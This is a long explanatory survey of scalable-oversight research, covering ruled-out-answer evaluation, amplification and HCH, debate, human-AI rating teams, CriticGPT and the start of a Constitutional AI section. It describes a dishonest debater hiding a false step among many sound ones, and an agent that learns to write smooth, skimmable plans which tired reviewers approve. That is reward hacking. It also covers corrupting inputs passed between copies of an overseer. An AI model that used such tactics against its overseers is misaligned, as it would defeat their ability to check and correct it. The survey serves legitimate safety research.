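### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Difficult questions often span several fields, so there may be no specialist who can say which answer is right. Specialists may still be able to rule out wrong answers, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method based on this. Its example is a cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's illness but is sure that it isn't a heart disease.

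The method needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For each question, the developers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is the one in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the developers have the correct answer; otherwise, they have an option that the specialist has ruled out, which the paper calls a complementary label.

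A large enough set of ruled-out options reveals how accurate an AI system is, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Let A be the system's accuracy, and let q be how often it picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it never picks a ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So

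q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)q

Yin and colleagues use the rate at which the system avoids the ruled-out option, v = 1 − q. Their equivalent formula is A = (K − 1)v − (K − 2).

Suppose a diagnostic system chooses among four kinds of disease, and specialists have ruled out one option in each of 300 cases. The system picked the ruled-out option in 30 of them, so q = 0.1 and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Simply counting how often it avoided the ruled-out option would give 90%.

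The developers must choose the specialist at random. A hospital would normally send a patient to the department that seems most likely to be right. If the developers did the same, the specialists would mostly rule out plausible options, which a system also tends to pick when it is mistaken. The system would then look less accurate than it is.

This method gives a less precise estimate than the same number of known answers would. The estimate has variance (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n with n ruled-out options, compared with A(1 − A)/n with n known answers. In the example above, the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points, whereas 300 known answers would have given 2.6. To match the precision of a given number of known answers, developers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options, which is about 3.9 times in this example. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, they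 need 71 times as many.

The paper checks the estimates on multiple-choice tests with known answers. The "ruled-out options" column uses 300 labels per test, or 120 for the small GPQA test. The last column combines some known answers with a larger number of ruled-out options, giving more weight to the more precise source. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Test | Accuracy on all known answers | Estimate from ruled-out options | Combined estimate |
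|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% ± 1.6 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 65.1% ± 1.4 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.9% ± 3.8 |

The averages are mostly close to the reference, but estimates from single runs that use only ruled-out options can be far off. The combined estimate does badly only on GPQA, where the estimate from the small sample of known answers was also too high.

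Yin and colleagues then used material that divides more naturally by profession. For medical abstracts sorted by disease, the combined estimate was 69.7%, against 70.4% from known answers alone. Japanese financial reports, sorted into 16 industries, were harder. On the original set of 496 reports, ruled-out options gave an accuracy of 10.8%, against 19.4% from known answers.

The team also used the estimates to improve AI systems. Two existing programs searched for good ways to arrange a language model's steps, and kept the arrangements that scored best when judged by the ruled-out options. These beat hand-designed arrangements on all three tests. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the team computed two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

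No specialists took part. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the known answers, so the simulated cardiologist never made a mistake. Real cardiologists would make some, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of the ruled-out options are correct and the system's true accuracy is 70%, the estimate drops to about 66% with four options and about 50% with 16. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy labels but did not test them.

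The scheme's one real advantage as a training signal is that it misses errors at random. The trainee cannot know whom the developers will ask, so no wrong option is safer than another. However, the trainee needs many rounds to learn anything. If an answer earns 1 unless the specialist rules it out, correct answers always earn 1, but wrong answers also earn 1 two times in three when there are four options, and 14 times in 15 when there are 16.

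Dividing the work among specialists loses its appeal if one of them has a blind spot. On a voting panel, other people look at the same answer, but here only the cardiologist judges the heart, so nobody will notice if they always overlook the same rare condition.

The method also needs a list of options that contains the right one, and a research summary has no such list. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form, as when engineers trace a fault in a large product by asking each team to confirm that its own component isn't at fault. A statistician and a pharmacologist could likewise each search a summary for errors in their own field, but both could miss an error that arises only from combining the two fields.

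### Delegating parts of the judgement

Amplification makes a stronger overseer by letting a weaker one delegate parts of its task to assistants or copies of itself. Hugh, the human overseer in Christiano's thought experiment, has 15 minutes to score a research summary that would take a pharmacologist two days to check. He could ask one assistant whether the summary reports the largest trial correctly, another whether it leaves out any trials in the literature, and a third whether the conclusion follows, given the first two answers. The second question is still too big, so that assistant divides it again. Hugh then scores the summary from the three assistants' short replies, without reading the trials himself.

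In 2016 Christiano named the limiting case of this idea HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In this thought experiment, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build such a machine, but Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement that practical systems could try to approximate.

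Even a finite version gets large quickly. If everyone asks five questions and the tree goes six levels below Hugh, it contains 19,531 people. At 15 minutes each, a single judgement takes them nearly 4,900 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

To make this practical, Christiano proposed training an AI system to stand in for the tree. Developers start with a simple version of Arthur, the agent that Hugh oversees, and give Hugh many copies of it as assistants. Hugh and his assistants are slow, but together they judge better than Hugh alone. Developers then use the team's judgements to train a new Arthur to produce directly what had taken the whole team. This step is called distillation. Hugh receives copies of the new Arthur, and the cycle repeats. The overseer is supposed to stay ahead of the trainee because it always consists of Hugh plus many copies of the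 trainee's predecessor.

The scheme rests on factored cognition, the assumption that people can do difficult work in small pieces without seeing the whole. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested a modest version of it with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read an entire review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, out of smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert also read the review and added quotations that undermined the argument.

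Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the argument passed only if all of its steps did. Each argument had three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 placed smaller claims between the main claim and the quotations, for an average of about four steps.

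Judges who saw only the bare claims had no basis for judging them, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 right. With the best settings for each depth, the whole procedure was 55% accurate at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. At depth 2 it accepted only one of 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of 24 true ones.

Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought saw the results before choosing the cut-off for the estimates and the rule for combining several judges' estimates of one step. Three reasonable choices of these settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought called the performance brittle and said the results did not establish a difference between depths 1 and 2.

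The setting that worked best at depth 2 in effect gave the most sceptical judge a veto, unlike the majority vote in the jury theorem. It took almost the lowest estimate that anyone gave for a step and rejected the whole argument if that estimate fell below 23%. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Because they shared this bias, one low estimate was better evidence than the group's average, which would have let more false claims through.

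### Tasks that do not divide

The mistakes in the film experiment show where the division failed. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", which a judge could easily take to mean teenagers. He meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review would have known this, but the clues were scattered across the text and no short quotation could replace them. Under one typical setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

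The method also had trouble with true claims. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound innovative without ever calling it innovative, so no single sentence makes the point. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and attributed many of the other failures to complicated steps or to mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. It had not tried its proposed remedies.

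In an informal experiment with programming puzzles, the obstacle was instead a lack of time. Volunteers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem and leaving notes for the next person. One participant recalled spending the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But people often have to understand a task before they can divide it well, and nobody in the relay had enough time to do that.

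Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made this an objection in principle. Suppose each member of the tree works for one day and can learn algebra in that time, but the problem requires an advanced technique from calculus. He doubted that such people could invent the technique together, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions would not protect anyone. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing the language. That person can produce fluent replies but cannot choose what they say.

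Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning whole, but he argued that dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so the task is to combine weak, safe agents in ways that add ability without introducing those kinds. He thought the two of them disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. The film reviews are at best a small start, since the arguments had about four steps and the method succeeded only modestly.

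A related objection compares HCH to a large bureaucracy. Critics say that organisations waste effort and lose information even when their members want the same thing. Defenders reply that much of this waste comes from people competing for credit, which copies of one person would have less reason to do. They add that a tree of copies could spend most of its labour on checking and coordination. The critics answer that small firms have coordination problems too, even when nobody in them seems to be gaming the system. Neither side has tested this on anything that resembles HCH, so the comparison with companies is suggestive at most.

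### A flaw hidden among many steps

Even a task that divides well may not be safe to judge in pieces. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported on debate experiments in which two people argued for different answers to a physics question in front of a judge who knew less. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was false, although neither could say where the mistake was. The honest debater then couldn't lead the judge to the exact step that was wrong, which the researchers had hoped would always be possible. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

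Their simplest illustration concerns a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and argues in two steps:

1. The number has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor of X or above.

At least one of the steps must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that there is an error somewhere in the proof that the quick test works.

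A judge might learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones, which were also long and which a single mistake could also invalidate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

Amplification has the same problem, since Hugh may receive a neat set of sub-questions that includes some his assistants cannot answer. Suppose an argument for a bad summary has 100 steps, one of which is false. If Hugh checks ten steps at random, he has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. The other 90% of the time he sees ten sound steps, just as he would if the summary were good. To be certain, he would have to check all 100, which delegating was meant to avoid.

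One proposed remedy is to make both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each can quote the other's contradictions and unsupported claims. Barnes accepted that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and the original hope was to verify arguments far too long for that.

Another remedy is to rely only on arguments whose conclusions hold even if a few steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 30% of the steps are false. If it is false, ten random checks will miss every false step less than 3% of the time. In 2025, theorists introduced a form of debate in which an honest debater needs about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their guarantee requires a similar kind of stability, in that tiny changes in the probability of each step must not change the conclusion. Much scientific evidence has this property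 because several trials support the same result, but mathematical proofs usually don't, and neither do safety arguments in which every step must be true.

Barnes and Christiano concluded more broadly that debate and delegation can check what people know through step-by-step reasoning, but are much less useful for checking what people know from having seen many examples. A physicist who feels that one approach to a problem will get messy, for instance, may have no steps to show.

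### Overseers who see everything and overseers who see ten words

The discussion so far has assumed that each person in the tree reads a reasonable amount. William Saunders (2018) pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that Christiano's proposal included two quite different overseers, and that people who found the scheme plausible were often picturing the wrong one.

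A high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day who can read as much of the material as that allows, including the replies from assistants. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a limited set. Anything larger has to pass from copy to copy unread, in the way that a postal worker forwards a sealed letter. According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10^30 would probably be unsafe. Saunders worked out roughly what an overseer could see at each size:

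| Type of input | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit is this severe for security reasons. A misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or an image that exploits a quirk of perception might corrupt whoever sees it. In a tree of copies, one corrupted member can pass the harmful input to the others, and a bigger tree has more members who might encounter one. If each of the 19,531 people in the earlier example had a one in 100,000 chance of meeting such an input, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of them did. If the set of allowed inputs is small enough, developers can look for the harmful ones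 in advance.

The same limit makes the person replaceable. If only 10^8 inputs are possible, developers could in principle record the person's response to each one and use the resulting lookup table instead. This would be impractical, since at one minute per entry it would take over 800 working years. But Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could perform some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. The tree's abilities then depend on how the tables fit together, which people have to work out beforehand.

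That preparation includes dividing tasks safely. Saunders warned against splitting the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" The split seems natural, but it yields an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, and the model may be wrong. A person who saw the whole request might notice that the result was absurd, but a table that receives ten words at a time would flag the problem only if someone had planned for it.

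Splitting a task into small parts loses much of what makes a human overseer attractive. People use knowledge that they cannot put into words, and they often need to see the whole task before they can use it. A translator who sees two words at a time will translate badly, however well they know both languages. Saunders concluded that humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and that an AI system trained in this way would learn from that explicit reasoning rather than learning to reason from humans themselves.

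Christiano accepted some of this loss. He suggested that the overseer could learn to use outside help safely, for example by treating a human translator's work with caution. He also thought that explicit steps could recover more than critics expected. He had played a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that claim by describing two lines that meet at an angle, and goes on to smaller details until the dispute concerns a single pixel. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. He based this on three rounds of play, and pictures may be a favourable case because everyone agrees on what a pixel shows.

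Saunders became more nervous about the approach than before, though he still saw uses for high-bandwidth oversight, such as a stopgap on limited tasks. The two versions fail in different ways on the research summary. A pharmacologist who reads a whole trial report may sense that the results are too tidy and start asking questions, but a persuasive enough report could also mislead them. An overseer who sees only ten words at a time is much harder to mislead, but won't suspect overly tidy results unless someone has already written rules for detecting them.

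## Does a person with AI tools judge better than the person or the AI alone?

A panel of people has human limits, including blind spots that many of its members share. An AI tool has different limits, so a person and a tool working together might correct each other's mistakes. For example, a pharmacologist with ten minutes to judge a research summary could have a program read the trials and point to the passages that matter. Such a pair usually judges better than the person alone. Outperforming the tool alone is harder, and a developer who could run the tool without the person needs to know whether adding the person improves the judgments.

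### The average team and its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a statistic called Hedges' g, which apart from a small-sample correction is

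g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Teams of a person and an AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, the team did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI system was 73% accurate on each task. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, still below the system's own 73%. The suggested explanation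 is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person heard the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

That arrangement demands a lot of the reviewer. When a person reviews an AI rater's yes-or-no verdicts, each right override fixes an error and each wrong override adds one, so the pair beats the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the AI gets 877 of 1,000 verdicts right, a reviewer who overturns 10% of the right verdicts adds about 88 errors and has to catch about 88 of the AI's 123 errors, or 71%, to break even. If the AI gets only 600 right, the same reviewer needs to catch just 15% of its errors to break even.

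This is a problem for oversight, which is hardest when the AI system is stronger than the person. The type of task is also a disadvantage, because teams showed losses when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a judge does (g = −0.27). They seemed to show gains when they created something (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative systems with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though this finding is only a correlation. AI agents did the searching, screening and data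 extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may be inaccurate. But the main pattern matches the one from the earlier review, which people had carried out by hand.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

One way to divide the work, called hybridisation, is to send each case to the human or the AI rater, whichever is likely to judge it better. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 1,918 sentences from their voting experiment. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether these supported the claims and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out runs with formatting faults and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of those runs that agreed with the majority as the rater's confidence. If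 20 of 33 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. A developer who had to pick one overseer for everything would pick the AI. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Handing over just those sentences gives

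share sent to people = 280 / 1,918 = 14.6%

gain = 14.6% × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

accuracy of the hybrid = 87.7% + 1.6 points = 89.3%

This worked because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy and because people did better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 after seeing the results on these same sentences, which makes the figure look a little better than it should. However, people and the AI together also beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs below 0.74.

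The gain is small because people judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Even if they had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. The AI rater was right on about 92% of the other 1,638, so roughly 125 errors remained that it had made with some confidence and no person had checked.

Those errors may be tolerable in a one-off quality check. They are more worrying in training, because a trainee can exploit any that are systematic, and those cases will never reach a human. Checking whether several runs of one model agree can't reveal the problem, because runs that all make the same mistake also agree. Developers could also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts, but this would reduce the labour that hybridisation saves.

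### Evidence without a verdict

In rater assistance, a human makes the judgment with help from an AI tool that supplies evidence, criticism or a suggested verdict. Jain and colleagues tried this on sentences that were hard for their AI rater. This was a demanding test because the tool was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was meant to help.

They split the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's work:

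- One group saw only the AI's web searches and their results.
- One saw the searches plus the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence.
- One saw two complete reports, with one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Only the searches with selected quotations produced a reliable improvement. The table compares raters who had this help with unaided raters and with raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The figures are averages for individual raters on the 280 hardest sentences.

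| What raters saw | All sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Searches and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Raters who saw the full report followed it, which helped them where the AI was right and hurt them where it was wrong. On sentences this hard, the two effects nearly cancelled. Researchers call the harmful effect over-reliance, meaning that people do worse on the tool's mistakes than they would have done alone. Raters who saw only quotations still had to reach a verdict themselves. The quotations may also have been useful when the AI's conclusion was wrong, because a model can find the right page and then misread it.

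Warnings, confidence scores and bonuses did little to stop raters from relying too much on the AI. All the assisted groups had read warnings that the tool could be mistaken. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence still did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes than unaided raters, even though the confidence was low and roughly correct on these sentences, which might have encouraged them to overrule it. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy less, and that drop could have been due to chance. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for every hour in which they reached 80% accuracy, but this did not reduce over-reliance.

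To test how much the quotations could improve the hybrid, the team collected more ratings with that display, an average of 6.4 per sentence, and took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. By the same arithmetic as before, 14.6% × (84.5 − 60.5) adds 3.5 points to the AI's 87.7%, and the published result is 91.3%. Raters completed about 15 ratings an hour, so each hard sentence took about 26 minutes of rating time.

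It is unclear how much the quotations contributed to that 91.3%. The last round was open to people who had taken part before, and they were getting better at the task. When Jain and colleagues later tested practised raters without assistance, individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. A hybrid with these unaided raters reached 90.3%. By then the quotations made no detectable difference on the hard sentences, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy to below the unaided level.

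A plausible reason is that beginners gain from searches they would not have thought to run, while practised raters run those searches anyway. The tool's errors, however, stay the same as raters gain experience. So a developer can't test a form of assistance once and then rely on it, and the test also needs repeating when the AI rater changes. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and there might be no cases left where ordinary people can improve on it.

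### AI critics

OpenAI had already tried a different kind of assistance on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, CriticGPT, to write comments pointing out errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

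Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's own summary, a second trainer preferred the team's reviews to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. The AI found the problems, and the person filtered out the false alarms. This helps training, because a false alarm lowers the score of good code. But filtering is a narrower job than overseeing, and it shrinks as the critic improves.

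CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks unrelated to code. ChatGPT was, or might have been, trained on those ratings, so human overseers working without AI help had missed errors that a machine could point out.

### Debate before a human judge

A critic gives the judge one side of the case. Debate adds an opponent, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser in this setup. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped human judges substantially,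 and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Hiding the text makes it easier for debate to succeed, because the judge starts out knowing almost nothing and the debaters can quote the missing facts. Real judges often already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, and had them judge factual claims about it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the time. Judges could ask questions, and a session took around 11 minutes.

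Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but that flat average hides two large movements. Adding up the published subgroups gives the following:

| Single adviser's position | Judges' accuracy before | Judges' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 61% | 37% |

People with a single adviser mostly ended up agreeing with it. Debate gave some protection against this. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

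*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people and newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters had no hidden text, and about half of the judges in each group began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

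The gain of 16 points is impressive, but the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% was less than 8 points above chance. If their errors were random, an error rate of 42.4% would shrink the average difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one to 15% of its full size. The errors were probably not random, because many of the judges shared a false belief. Letting small groups vote, with more weight for confident members, brought accuracy to 65.3%. In a pooled sample with an accuracy of 61.3%, keeping only judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of the judgements.

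Debate fares worse against AI alone. Carro and colleagues also put these questions to five commercial models, which answered 85% to 93% of them correctly before they were shown any debate. Asking a model would therefore have produced more correct answers to these questions than holding a debate in front of a person. But the models' training data may have contained the facts, so the result doesn't show how they would do on questions that nobody has answered yet.

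Debate does not always help either. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw two opposing reports scored 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group, although the difference could be due to chance. The reports did not mislead raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, but they did not help on the others. The tool had not been trained to argue both sides, and many raters may have skipped its two reports because they were twice as long as any other display.

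### Which tools leave the judgement with the person?

Suppose a pharmacologist approves a research summary because an AI assistant has explained that its statistics are sound. If they couldn't have judged the statistics themselves, the approval rests on the assistant's judgement. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a post on an online forum, proposes that developers avoid this by training AI systems only for behaviour that people feel they can judge competently, unaided or with conventional tools. The post excludes from these tools any assistant trained by reinforcement learning to do "highly interpretive work".

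The main objection in the post is that AI assistance makes the case for safety circular. If people use an AI assistant to judge whether a new system is safe, developers must already have established that the assistant is safe, perhaps with the help of an earlier one. Nobody has yet built the first safe assistant on which this chain would depend. The post accepts that this rules out some ambitions, such as building an AI chief executive, because unaided people cannot judge whether its strategy is good.

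A commenter on the post rejects this bargain, arguing that the danger comes from how capable a model is, not from which tasks developers train it to perform. If companies keep building more capable models but train them only on results they can measure in the world, they will have systems that are very good at producing those results by any means, including manipulation. On this view, people who fear such systems should press companies to stop building them. Asking safety researchers not to align them on complex tasks leaves the systems in place and gives up a way to make them safer. The post's author replied that the two demands are compatible, because either would require people to be worried and coordinated enough to act.

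The evidence on accuracy supports the critics of the restriction. People judging without help already make mistakes on quite ordinary material, as Wen and colleagues' readers and the people who rated ChatGPT's faulty training data did. If developers trained only on what people can judge reliably without help, they would have very little to train on.

The circularity objection still holds. The assistants that helped people were honest, at least in the sense that nobody had trained or told them to deceive. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser was assigned the wrong side, it argued for falsehoods, and people did much worse than they had unaided. So the benefit of an assistant depends on whether it is honest, which the person using it can't easily check.

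It is also unclear which tools count as conventional. Search engines use machine learning to rank results, yet few people would say that they take over the judgement. Jain and colleagues' results suggest asking instead what work the tool leaves for the person. Their software checked that each quotation matched its source word for word, and raters could open the page to read more. The raters could check everything the tool showed them, and they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

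Even so, they could not check what the assistant had left out. An assistant can omit the one trial that disagrees and quote all the others accurately. A second assistant with a reason to look for that trial would offer some protection, which is an argument for combining selected evidence with debate. None of these experiments tried that combination with trained debaters.

The post does allow one use for AI-assisted judgement, as an additional filter before release. Developers would release a system only if people had approved it both with and without assistance. In a hypothetical case, unaided people pass 60% of unsafe systems and assisted people pass 30%. If their errors are independent, 18% pass both checks. If the assisted group passes only unsafe systems that the unaided group would also pass, the figure is 30%. The double check can never let through more unsafe systems than the stricter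 check alone, though it will also reject more safe ones. It is attractive for occasional release decisions, but in training a system would have many chances to find behaviour that satisfies both groups.

### When the person stops contributing

Working with AI can change how well people judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They focus on agents, AI systems that carry out many steps with little direction. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People who receive many mostly harmless requests begin to approve them without much thought. Since they no longer do the work themselves, they also lose the skill they would need to spot a bad request. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation"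 in 1983, when she observed that operators become less prepared for the rare cases a machine can't handle as it takes over more of the work.

Training could make the problem worse. If developers count approvals as successes, a tired reviewer who approves whatever reads smoothly will reward smooth writing. The agent then learns to present confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely. This is reward hacking that exploits lapses in the reviewer's attention, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

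Mitchell and colleagues reviewed other people's research and ran no experiment of their own. Their evidence includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and research on tasks such as essay writing. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, improved with practice. Both findings can be true, because those raters kept checking facts themselves and many worked without the tool. Someone who only approves an agent's plans gets no such practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies that would restore it, such as regular sessions without AI and requiring reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. They concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

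They also list signs that a reviewer has stopped judging:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise as the work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer overrules the AI less and less often, especially on complex work.
- The reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes go up.
- The reviewer misses known errors that someone has planted in the AI's output.

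Most of these results can have innocent explanations too, since experts work faster than beginners and an AI system that improves deserves fewer objections. Planted errors give more direct evidence if they resemble the mistakes the system would make. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse any of these measurements for workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without paying closer attention.

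A reviewer can show all of these signs of alertness without making the verdicts more accurate. To measure the reviewer's effect, developers need some cases with known answers, along with the AI's verdict and the reviewer's final decision on each. They can then count how many of the reviewer's overrides were right. A reviewer who overturns 20 verdicts in 1,000, 12 of them rightly, leaves four more correct verdicts than the AI had alone. If only eight of the overrides are right, there are four fewer. Twenty overrides are too few to prove much, because a reviewer whose overrides were each as likely to be wrong as right would still get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who never overrules the AI has no effect on the rewards.

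Studies seldom measure how well the AI does alone, which this comparison requires. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review came with that measurement. Whether a person with AI tools passes the test also depends on which cases are counted. Jain and colleagues' first raters would have failed it on the full set of sentences, where the AI was more accurate, but passed it on the 280 where the AI was unsure.

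## Can another AI system be the overseer?

Across all the sentences in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI rater was right more often than the people. Given such results, a developer may want to let an AI system do all the scoring. Anthropic did this in 2022 for one part of a model's training.

### How Constitutional AI replaces human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They used no human labels for harm. Instead, people provided guidance on harm through a "constitution" of 16 short principles and a few worked examples. The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone, so it tended to go along with harmful requests.

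In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a request that is meant to provoke harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and have the model criticise its answer in that light. The model writes that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
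3. The model rewrites the answer and now advises against the break-in.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with other principles until there are four revisions.
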